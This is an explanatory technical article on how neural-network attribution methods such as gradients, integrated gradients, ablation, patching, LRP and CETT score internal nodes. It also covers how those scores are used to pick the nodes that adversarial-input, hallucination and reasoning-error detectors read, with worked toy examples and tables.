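# How reliable neural network attribution methods are, and what happens when they choose the nodes a detector watches

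## What does it mean to select a network's nodes by attribution?

An attribution method scores the parts of a neural network, or of its input, by how much they contribute to a particular output. Researchers first used these scores to explain single predictions, for instance by colouring the pixels that contributed most to the label "dog". Some have since built detectors that use only the highest-scoring parts of the network. Such detectors exist for adversarial inputs (images or texts altered slightly to make the network err), hallucinations (fluent but false statements from a language model) and faulty steps of reasoning.

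A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Here, a node is any internal unit that can be scored. It can be a single neuron, a channel in an image network (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the whole image) or an attention head (a unit that moves information between word positions in a language model). It can also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a much longer list, mostly zeros, whose entries are easier to interpret. A node's activation is its value on a given input.

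The gradient of the output with respect to a node is the rate at which the output changes when that node's activation changes slightly. If raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient is 3. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every input feature at once, whereas removing *d* features one at a time takes at least *d* runs, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write the attribution score of the *i*-th input feature as φᵢ(x) and that of the *k*-th internal component as γₖ(x), and show that much the same techniques produce both.

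Most attribution methods originally scored only input features. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes the usual way to apply them to internal nodes. One splits the network in two, so that f_full(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)), and treats the early part, f_pre, as preprocessing. The activations at the split then serve as the input, and each internal node is scored as a pixel would be.

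### From scores to a detector

A detector is a classifier or anomaly score that flags inputs or outputs of a chosen kind. Building one by attribution takes four steps:

1. Score the nodes, or the connections between them.
2. Keep those whose scores pass a threshold. This rule is the attribution filter.
3. Read the survivors' activations or scores as a list of numbers that describes the case at hand.
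4. Train the detector on those lists.

Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, applied this method to images, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for the scores. LRP, introduced in 2015, passes the network's output value backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the nodes by fixed rules; a node's portion is its relevance. Nwaigwe and colleagues kept the top 1% of connections and treated them as a graph. For each node they computed the number of outgoing minus incoming connections, and a measure of how close it is to the other nodes. They fed these quantities, along with the relevance of the remaining connections between the last two layers, into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights its inputs and returns a probability.

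*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) applies a later version of the pipeline to a language model's written reasoning. It replaced blocks of the model with transcoders, which are networks that imitate each block using a few active features. It then traced which features influenced the output of each reasoning step and pruned the resulting graph to the nodes and connections that carried about 80% of the total influence. A classifier predicted whether the step was correct from summary figures on how many features survived, how active and influential they were, and how densely they connected. Unlike a 1% rule, which fixes how many connections survive, an 80% rule lets that number vary with the input, so the number itself can serve as evidence.

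The reasons for discarding most of the network are older than any of these detectors. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003), written for fields such as gene analysis, where a dataset may have tens of thousands of variables, gives three aims for selecting among them: better prediction, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Nwaigwe and colleagues used only the last two layers' connections because recording all of them would take too much memory. Prediction suffers when nodes outnumber examples. Given ten thousand activations and a few hundred labelled cases, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the cases perfectly, even if it has to rely on coincidences, and then fail on new ones. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result: in all four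 language models tested, a classifier that read an entire layer did worse than one that read 500 neurons.

The main appeal of selecting nodes by attribution is probably the hope of understanding a detector's alarms. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of neurons that could serve as "interpretable indicators for detection", and an alarm tied to a few dozen nodes at least gives an engineer somewhere to look. Selecting nodes may not save computation, though. The detector reads fewer nodes, but the attribution scores still have to be computed, and Zhao and colleagues, who need a new graph for every reasoning step, consider their own method too computationally demanding for practical use.

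### Three claims behind a high score

People take a high attribution score to mean at least three different things: that the node supplied part of this output (contribution), that changing the node would change the output (dependence), or that the node's activation helps to tell whether the detector's target is present (information). Only the last is strictly necessary for a detector, and it is the one attribution methods were not designed to measure.

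A planning committee shows that contributing to a result, being able to change it, and providing evidence about its cause are different things. Seven members approve a building by five votes to two, and an investigator wants to detect bribery. One member, who votes yes on every application, contributed a fifth of the winning votes. The building would still have passed by four to three if that member had voted no, and a vote that never varies provides no evidence of bribery. The chair has no vote and contributed nothing to the tally, but could have reversed the result with a veto. The chair has never used the veto, so it provides no evidence of bribery either. The clerk has neither a vote nor a veto, but knows who has taken money and fidgets whenever it happens, so the clerk is the only one of the three the investigator should watch.

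Networks have counterparts to all of them. The yes-voter resembles one of the children in a classic example from the philosophy of causation, which Mueller (2024) applies to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so taking one away changes nothing. Similarly, two neurons may each push a third close to its ceiling. Ablation sets a node to zero or to its average and measures the change in output, so ablating either neuron alone will show almost no effect. It is uncertain how often this happens. Language models do contain backup nodes that take over when another node is ablated, but according to Mueller, nobody had yet demonstrated exact simultaneous redundancy in a large model.

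An inactive node is like the unused veto. Setting the node to zero changes nothing because it is already at zero, so its effect appears only when its activation is forced up. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores, each with a maximum of about 1. The input score measures how closely a feature tracks related words in the text the model reads, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model produce such words. A feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate amplification did not steer the text towards the word, and strong amplification only made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81,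 and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, features rarely scored high on both. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) had similarly found that the neurons that encode a grammatical attribute, such as number or gender, overlap only partly with the neurons the model uses for it.

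A node can also contribute, and matter, without carrying information of its own. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model gives age some weight to correct for it. In their simplest version, the first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is independent of it. The best linear model adds the two inputs and recovers Y exactly, so X₂ gets a weight of 1, the same as X₁. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, plain gradients and several other popular methods among those that give such variables non-zero scores.

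The score is still valid as a measure of contribution, since X₂ does enter the sum, and a detector can use X₂ by reading it together with X₁. But the score doesn't show that X₂ tracks Y, and it is even less informative for choosing a detector's nodes, because the detector has a different target from the network. The network usually decides something like "dog or cat", while the detector decides "tampered with or not", and a node may contribute a lot to the first decision but carry no information about the second.

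### Selecting with and without labels

Filters differ in which claim they test. Output-based selection chooses nodes by their share in the network's output and uses no labels for the thing to be detected. Zhao and colleagues select nodes this way. They use labels of correct and incorrect steps only at the fourth stage of the pipeline, when the classifier learns what the surviving graph looks like in each case. The surviving nodes also change from input to input. This approach assumes that the thing to be detected changes which nodes drive the output, or how strongly they drive it.

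Label-based selection chooses nodes by how well they separate labelled examples. Gao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions, labelled them true or false, and measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model produced the words of the answer. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and kept the neurons whose weights were not zero. The neuron scores resemble attribution, but they don't measure contribution to the final answer, and the labels decide which neurons are kept. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeats the procedure but excludes every question that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

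A set of neurons chosen with labels is normally fixed, so it takes little compute to run, but it may fit the labelled sample too closely. To reduce this risk, *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a hallucination detector, divides 8,000 samples from one dataset into three folds, ranks the neurons separately for each fold, and prefers those selected in the most folds. It then uses the same neurons on other datasets and retrains only the final classifier. Ranking neurons one by one would, however, discard the suppressor in the blood-pressure example, and the detector would lose the correction for age.

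A detector can use both attribution and labelled images to select nodes. Nwaigwe and colleagues built a second detector that starts from the same relevance-filtered graphs, then uses labelled images to choose among the nodes. It keeps those whose number of outgoing connections minus incoming connections was higher on average for normal images than for adversarial ones.

Many of these detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. A probe's accuracy alone does not show that its nodes were well chosen. Antverg and Belinkov paired two kinds of probe with several neuron rankings, including a random ranking and reversed ones, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe with a random or reversed ranking outperformed the other probe with its own best ranking. Measuring what selection adds therefore requires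 holding the classifier fixed and changing only the nodes. The control is usually the same number of random nodes, as Gao and colleagues used, or the full layer, which Vankadaru and colleagues tested as well.

### Scoring the detector itself

Suppose that a detector scores ten answers from a language model, four of them hallucinated, and that a higher score means more suspicion.

| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
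|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

With the cut-off at 6, the detector flags three of the four hallucinations, so its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, is 0.75. It does not flag four of the six correct answers, so its specificity, the share of negative cases it does not flag, is 0.67. Lowering the cut-off to 4 raises sensitivity to 1 and reduces specificity to 0.5.

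AUROC does away with the choice of cut-off. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Vankadaru and colleagues rank single neurons by the same count, in the form

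$$A = \frac{R_1 - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

where R₁ is the sum of the positive cases' ranks, n₁ the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negative ones. In the example this is (30 − 10)/24. They take the larger of A and 1 − A, so that a neuron that goes quiet during hallucinations ranks as high as one that becomes active.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* that a value well below 0.5 often means someone has read the scale the wrong way round. They also warn that two tests with the same AUROC can perform differently, if one curve lies higher at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones. This matters more when errors are rare. In Zhao and colleagues' dataset of logical expressions, only 0.2% of the reasoning steps were wrong. In a thousand such steps, the detector in the table,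 with its cut-off at 6, would raise more than 300 false alarms when only two steps were wrong, and its AUROC would still be 0.83.

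## How do the main methods give a node its score?

Every detector of this kind starts with a score for each node, and the scoring methods can disagree completely even on a function of two variables:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network to show what gradients and ablation miss. The network has two input nodes, a and b, a hidden node h = ReLU(1 − a − b), and an output y = 1 − h. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. So y equals a + b while that sum is below 1, then stays at 1 however large a and b become, which engineers call saturation. In the paper's example, a and b are both 1, so h is 0 and y is 1. If both were 0, h would be 1 and y would be 0, so a and b together account for the whole difference in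 y.

### Gradient times activation and integrated gradients

The cheapest score that involves the output multiplies a node's activation nₖ by the gradient of the output f:

$$s_k = n_k \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial n_k}$$

Gradient-times-activation scores a node by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A node with activation 2 and gradient 3 scores 6. The score estimates how far the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same as it dropped. The estimate is exact in a purely linear network. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all nodes.

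In the example, the gradient of y with respect to a is 1 below saturation and 0 above it. At a = b = 0.4 the gradient is 1, so both nodes score 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the scores add up to y, which is 0.8. At a = b = 1, where both activations are at their strongest, the gradient is 0, so both nodes score 1 × 0 = 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to avoid this. They compare the input x with a reference input x′, such as a black image, and collect gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

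$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at small, equal steps from x′ to x, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′. On the path from a = b = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so a and b each score 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between y at the input and y at the reference. This property, called completeness, holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, each with a forward and a backward pass.

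The result depends on the reference. If the path started from a = b = 0.5, where y is already 1, the gradient would be zero along the whole path and both scores would be zero again.

A hidden node needs a slightly different formula, because its activation doesn't usually move in a straight line when the input does. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduces conductance, which splits the integrated gradient of each input among the hidden nodes it passes through. Summed over the inputs, the conductance of node k is

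$$\mathrm{Cond}_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial n_k}\,\frac{d n_k}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that this total equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer. A program therefore only needs to multiply the gradient at the node by the change in its activation since the previous step, and add up the products over all steps. The scores in any one layer again sum to f(x) − f(x′). *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this form on a cross-encoder, a search model that reads a query and a text together and scores how well they match.

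In the example, h falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of the path, while the gradient of y with respect to h is −1. The conductance of h is therefore (−1) × (−1) = 1, which is the whole change in y. Gradient times activation uses the activation at the end of the path, where h is 0, so it gives h a score of zero even though the fall in h changed y.

Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, a remedy that needs less computation. It replaces gradients with ratios of finite differences from a reference. From the reference a = b = 0 to the input a = b = 1, the sum inside the ReLU changes by −2 and h changes by −1, so the ratio across the ReLU is 0.5. Multiplying the ratios back through the network gives a and b 0.5 each. This takes one forward pass on the reference, one on the input and one backward pass.

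### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces the estimate with an experiment. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the leave-one-out score as

$$\mathrm{LOO}_k = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})$$

where the second term is the output with item k removed. This takes one forward pass per node, on top of the original run.

Ablation handles the one-variable function that Sundararajan and colleagues use against gradients, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The gradient there is zero, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 1. Ablation can fail, however, when two nodes are redundant. If a is set to 0 and b stays at 1, their sum is 1 and y does not change. The same happens if b is removed and a is kept, so both nodes score zero, even though ablating both lowers y by 1. An analyst could look for such cases by ablating every pair, but 1,000 nodes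 form 499,500 pairs, and larger redundant groups would still go unnoticed.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input x\*:

$$\mathrm{AP}_k = f\big(x \,;\, n_k \leftarrow n_k(x^*)\big) - f(x)$$

Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, x and x\*, then runs it on x again for each node, with that node's activation copied from the x\* run. For N nodes this takes N + 2 forward passes. The copied value is one the network really produces, whereas zero may lie outside a node's usual range. The analyst can also choose which inputs to contrast, such as two sentences that differ in one name.

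A node's score depends on the direction of the copy. Copying a = 0 into the run with a = b = 1 leaves y at 1, so a scores 0, and so does b by symmetry. Copying a = 1 into the run with a = b = 0 raises y from 0 to 1, so a scores 1, and again so does b. Mueller therefore advises testing in both directions.

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AP}}_k = \big(n_k(x^*) - n_k(x)\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_k}\right|_{x}$$

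Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node. If all the replacement values are zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation with the sign reversed. In the example, the formula gives 0 from the saturated side and 1 from the other, exactly as real patching does. In general, it is accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays constant between the two activations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient-based scores can already replace compute-intensive interventions in locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, and suggests that LRP might do this even better.

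### Layer-wise relevance propagation

At each step back from the output, LRP divides a node's relevance among the nodes in the layer below. A node j in the upper layer receives the sum

$$z_j = \sum_i n_i w_{ij} + c_j$$

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection from the lower node i, and cⱼ is its bias, a constant learned in training. The epsilon rule divides j's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what each lower node put into this sum:

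$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{n_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through a non-linear function with one input and one output, such as ReLU. One forward and one backward pass give all nodes their relevance, including those in hidden layers.

The rules aim at conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output:

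$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = f(x)$$

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. Conserving relevance in this way gives the scores a scale. If the output is 10 and a node's relevance is 3, the node accounts for three tenths of its layer's total.

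Biases take part of the relevance and pass none of it on. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts this part as preserved, because the original method treats a bias as an extra node whose activation is always 1. The scores of the nodes that an analyst ranks can still add up to much less than the output. Arras and colleagues point out that the input scores add up to exactly the output only when all biases are zero, and that setting them to zero is a useful way to test LRP code.

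In the example, whether a and b score 0 or 0.5 depends on a convention for handling biases. The output is y = 1 − h, where the 1 is a bias and h contributes −1 × 0 = 0. All of the relevance goes to the bias, so h, a and b get none. Achtibat and colleagues mention the alternative of spreading a bias's share equally over the node's inputs. The full relevance of 1 would then go to h and on to the sum 1 − a − b, which equals −1. There the epsilon rule assigns 1 to a, 1 to b and −1 to the bias, and spreading the −1 leaves a and b with 0.5 each.

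The usual convention gives the same zeros as gradient times activation because the epsilon rule then reduces to that method in a ReLU network. Suppose that an upper node's relevance equals its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = nⱼgⱼ. If its ReLU is active, then nⱼ = zⱼ, and the two cancel in the epsilon rule. This leaves nᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, which is the lower node's activation times its own gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input whenever the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The saturation example shows that the epsilon rule with the usual treatment of biases does not avoid flat regions, although Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT among the methods that avoid them by taking large steps.

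Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Suppose that node j has relevance 3 and no bias, and has received +4 from one lower node and −1 from another. The epsilon rule gives them 4 and −1. If the contributions had been +4 and −3.9, it would have given them 120 and −117, because it divides by the tiny sum of 0.1. The gamma rule, as Anders and colleagues write it, damps such swings by giving extra weight to positive connections:

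$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{n_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_m n_m\,(w_{mj} + \gamma w_{mj}^{+})}\, R_j$$

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the near-cancelling pair gets about 5.9 and −2.9. With γ = 0, the rule is the epsilon rule without the stabiliser. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule for the linear layers of image models, whose attributions are otherwise noisy. They don't use it for language models, where they saw no noise.

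The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately. Nwaigwe and colleagues used it to score the connections in their adversarial-image detector:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{n_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_m n_m w_{mj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{n_i w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_m n_m w_{mj}^{-}}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The condition on α and β keeps the total constant. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two lower nodes get 6 and −3. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 3 and 0, and inhibiting nodes get no relevance. The choice of rule can therefore change which connections rank in the top 1%. None of the three rules gives relevance to a node whose activation is zero, so h in the example would still score zero.

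### Attention and normalisation

Language models contain two operations that these rules do not cover. An attention head computes three vectors for each word position: a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

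Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Since A and V both depend on the input, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit for their product. Normalisation layers are the other difficulty, because they divide activations by their spread. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated what happens to gradient times input there. The share of the relevance that gets through a normalisation layer is

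$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where ϵ is a small constant built into the layer. With a variance of 1 and ϵ = 10⁻⁶, that is about a millionth.

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants. Each operation then becomes a weighted sum, to which the epsilon rule applies. Later papers call this CP-LRP. It takes only a short piece of code to block the gradient at the attention weights and the divisor, then compute gradient times input. This runs as fast as plain gradient times input. The drawback is that queries and keys always receive zero relevance.

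AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, divides each product equally between its two factors. The attention weight from position j to position i receives

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

and the value Vᵢₚ receives the same terms summed over j. The relevance of the weights then goes back through the softmax to its inputs, the raw comparison scores sᵢ:

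$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_m R_{A_m}\Big)$$

From there it splits equally again, between queries and keys. For normalisation layers the relevance passes through unchanged.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP give different scores when a head attends to two words with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. CP-LRP gives the two values 3 and 2. AttnLRP gives them 1.5 and 1, and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights. If the raw scores behind those weights were 1.10 and 0, the first receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second receives zero. The negative sign makes sense because attending more to the first word would pull the average down towards 4. The rest of the weights' relevance goes to what Achtibat and colleagues describe as a hidden bias in the softmax, which returns equal positive weights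 even when all its inputs are zero.

A filter based on CP-LRP can therefore never keep a query or key node, however much the model depends on where a head attends. AttnLRP can score such nodes, though You and colleagues prove that its equal split makes the scores depend on how a program groups its multiplications. Each method needs one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, too, is gradient times input on a modified network, and their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original library. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) defines LRP rules for 47 elementary operations instead of for whole layers, so engineers don't have to write new code for each new type of model.

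### CETT: a neuron's share of its layer

Several hallucination detectors use a score that needs no backward pass. It applies to the feed-forward layers of a language model, which alternate with the attention layers. A neuron j in such a layer has an activation nⱼ and a vector of output weights wⱼ, and the layer's output is the sum of all the vectors nⱼwⱼ. Gao and colleagues divide the length of one neuron's vector by the length of the sum:

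$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert n_j w_j \rVert_2}{\big\lVert \sum_m n_m w_m \big\rVert_2}$$

They prefer this to the plain activation because a very active neuron with tiny output weights hardly affects the layer's output.

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from research on faster models. To find out how many neurons a model could skip, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, added up the vectors of all neurons below some size and divided the length of that sum by the length of the layer's output. Their CETT therefore describes a whole group of weak neurons. In LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta, leaving out the weakest 70% or so gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. The hallucination studies apply the ratio to one neuron at a time, but they don't all use the same formula. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026)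 uses the same ratio as Gao and colleagues, while *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) leaves out the denominator and expands CETT as "Contribution Estimation Through Tokenlevel Traits". CETT values from these papers are not directly comparable.

Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron, but it is a fraction only when all the neurons' contributions point in the same direction. If one neuron adds 3 to the layer's output and another subtracts 2, the total is 1 and their CETT scores are 3 and 2. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a neuron's contribution points in the same direction as the total or against it.

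CETT measures how much a neuron contributes to its layer's output, not how much the network's final answer depends on that neuron. For example, if a layer has two neurons, a = b = 1, and outputs −a − b = −2, each neuron has a CETT of 0.5, even if the rest of the network ignores the layer. Vankadaru and colleagues found that detection worked about equally well with CETT and with plain activations, with AUROC differing by no more than 0.003 in almost all cases. They regard CETT mainly as a way to make neurons comparable.

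### What a filter would keep

For a network with N nodes and a single input, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Passes | Score of a and of b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 20–300 forward and backward | 0.5 |
| Single ablation | N + 1 forward | 0 |
| Activation patching, zeros into ones | N + 2 forward | 0 |
| Activation patching, ones into zeros | N + 2 forward | 1 |
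| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 or 1, by direction |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| CETT | 1 forward | 0.5 |

A filter with any positive threshold discards a and b when the scores come from gradient times activation, single ablation or the epsilon rule, even though y depends only on them. It keeps both when the scores come from integrated gradients or CETT. A filter that keeps a fixed number of nodes has to fill its places even when scores are tied at zero, so it may keep a and b, or it may instead keep nodes that do nothing.

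If a filter chooses nodes afresh for each input, gradient times activation keeps a and b at 0.4 but drops them at 1. A detector that uses the list of kept nodes would register this as a change in the network's behaviour. That change might even be useful for detection, if the inputs the detector should flag saturate fewer nodes than normal inputs do. But an engineer would be wrong to assume that the missing nodes were unused, because these nodes drop out when they saturate.

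Some methods take too much compute to score every neuron in a large model. The model in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* has 64 layers with 27,648 feed-forward neurons each, or 1.77 million in all. Ablating them one at a time would take 1.77 million forward passes per input, while CETT takes one. This probably explains much of CETT's popularity in hallucination research, even though its scores are among the least informative about the output.

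### From many inputs to one ranking

Each of these scores applies to one input, and in a language model often to one token (a word or part of a word). To choose a fixed set of nodes, a researcher has to combine the scores across inputs and tokens, and different ways of combining them favour different nodes.

Each method first has to choose which tokens to measure neurons on. Gao and colleagues average each neuron's CETT over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over all the others. When they train the classifier that picks the neurons, only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses count as positive examples. The other tokens in those responses count as negative, which makes the classifier less likely to pick neurons that are active throughout. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* averages over the tokens of one field of a reference. Vankadaru and colleagues use only the last token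 of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

When a node's scores are averaged over inputs, positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose one node scores +2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half, while another always scores 0.5. The plain averages are 0 and 0.5, so the second node ranks higher. The averages of the absolute values are 2 and 0.5, so the first node ranks higher. Absolute values suit a search for nodes that matter in either direction, but noise also raises a node's average. Nwaigwe and colleagues rank signed relevance in descending order, so their graph leaves out connections with strongly negative relevance along with the irrelevant ones.

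*How Important Is a Neuron?* sums conductance over related neurons in a layer. Summing over the positions of a convolutional channel gives the channel one score in the same way. But positive and negative scores within a channel can cancel, and a large channel can outrank a small one just because it has more positions.

Applying one threshold to the whole network also compares layers whose scores may not be comparable. Under LRP, every layer's relevance adds up to the same output, apart from what the biases absorb. The average node in a layer of 100 therefore has ten times the relevance of the average node in a layer of 1,000, so a network-wide top 1% tends to favour narrow layers. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that neurons' raw outputs grow with depth in LLaMA-2 7B, so a single threshold on output size would favour the later layers. CETT reduces this problem by dividing by the layer's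 own output.

Choosing nodes separately in each layer avoids comparing them across layers, but it selects some from every layer, even layers with no useful nodes. *Sparsing Law* (2024) sets a limit on the group version of CETT, then finds the threshold that meets this limit in each layer by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. This keeps more neurons in layers where contributions are evenly spread than in layers where a few neurons dominate. Vankadaru and colleagues test a probe on every layer, then keep the top k neurons from the layer where it performs best.

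Gao and colleagues select neurons through the strength of the penalty in their classifier rather than with an explicit cutoff. They choose the strength that maximises the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the language model's performance on trivia questions while the selected neurons are suppressed. The second term is meant to exclude neurons that are necessary for the model's other tasks, even if some of them would have helped to flag a hallucination.

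## Why do attribution methods disagree?

Attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure different quantities, use different reference inputs or pass relevance back by different rules. Researchers also apply them to different parts of the network. A single node can show most of these differences. Suppose it computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so y = 2.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
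|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, input set to zero | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 2 | 0 |

### Slope, removal and share

The gradient is a local slope, leave-one-out measures the effect of removing an input, and LRP and integrated gradients divide a total among the inputs. Removing x₁ lowers y from 2 to 0, and removing x₂ raises it from 2 to 3, so their leave-one-out scores are 2 and −1. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to any particular total, and these add up to 1.

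Ranking inputs by slope and by contribution can produce opposite orders, even in a linear model. If f = 10x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 5, the slopes (gradients) are 10 and 1, but the contributions (gradient times input) are 1 and 5. A filter that can keep only one node would keep x₁ if it used gradients and x₂ if it used gradient times input, and neither choice would be a mistake.

This split appears in real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower is a credit risk. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly on every model and measure of agreement tested.

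Removal and share differ when the output doesn't change linearly with the input. Gradient times input predicts that y will fall by 3 if x₁ drops to zero, but the ReLU stops y from falling by more than 2. The same applies to internal nodes. According to *MINAR* (2026), attribution patching is to activation patching what gradient times input is to removing parts of the input.

### Reference inputs

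Integrated gradients uses an explicit reference, while gradient times input uses an implicit one. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that gradient times input is a first-order expansion with zero as the reference. Changing the reference can remove a node from the ranking. With (2, 1) as the reference, x₂ scores 0 because it equals its reference value, although it still lowers y. Similarly, a node whose activation is always 5 can score highly against a reference of zero but scores 0 against its own average. This node contributes to the result, but it gives a detector no evidence because its activation never changes.

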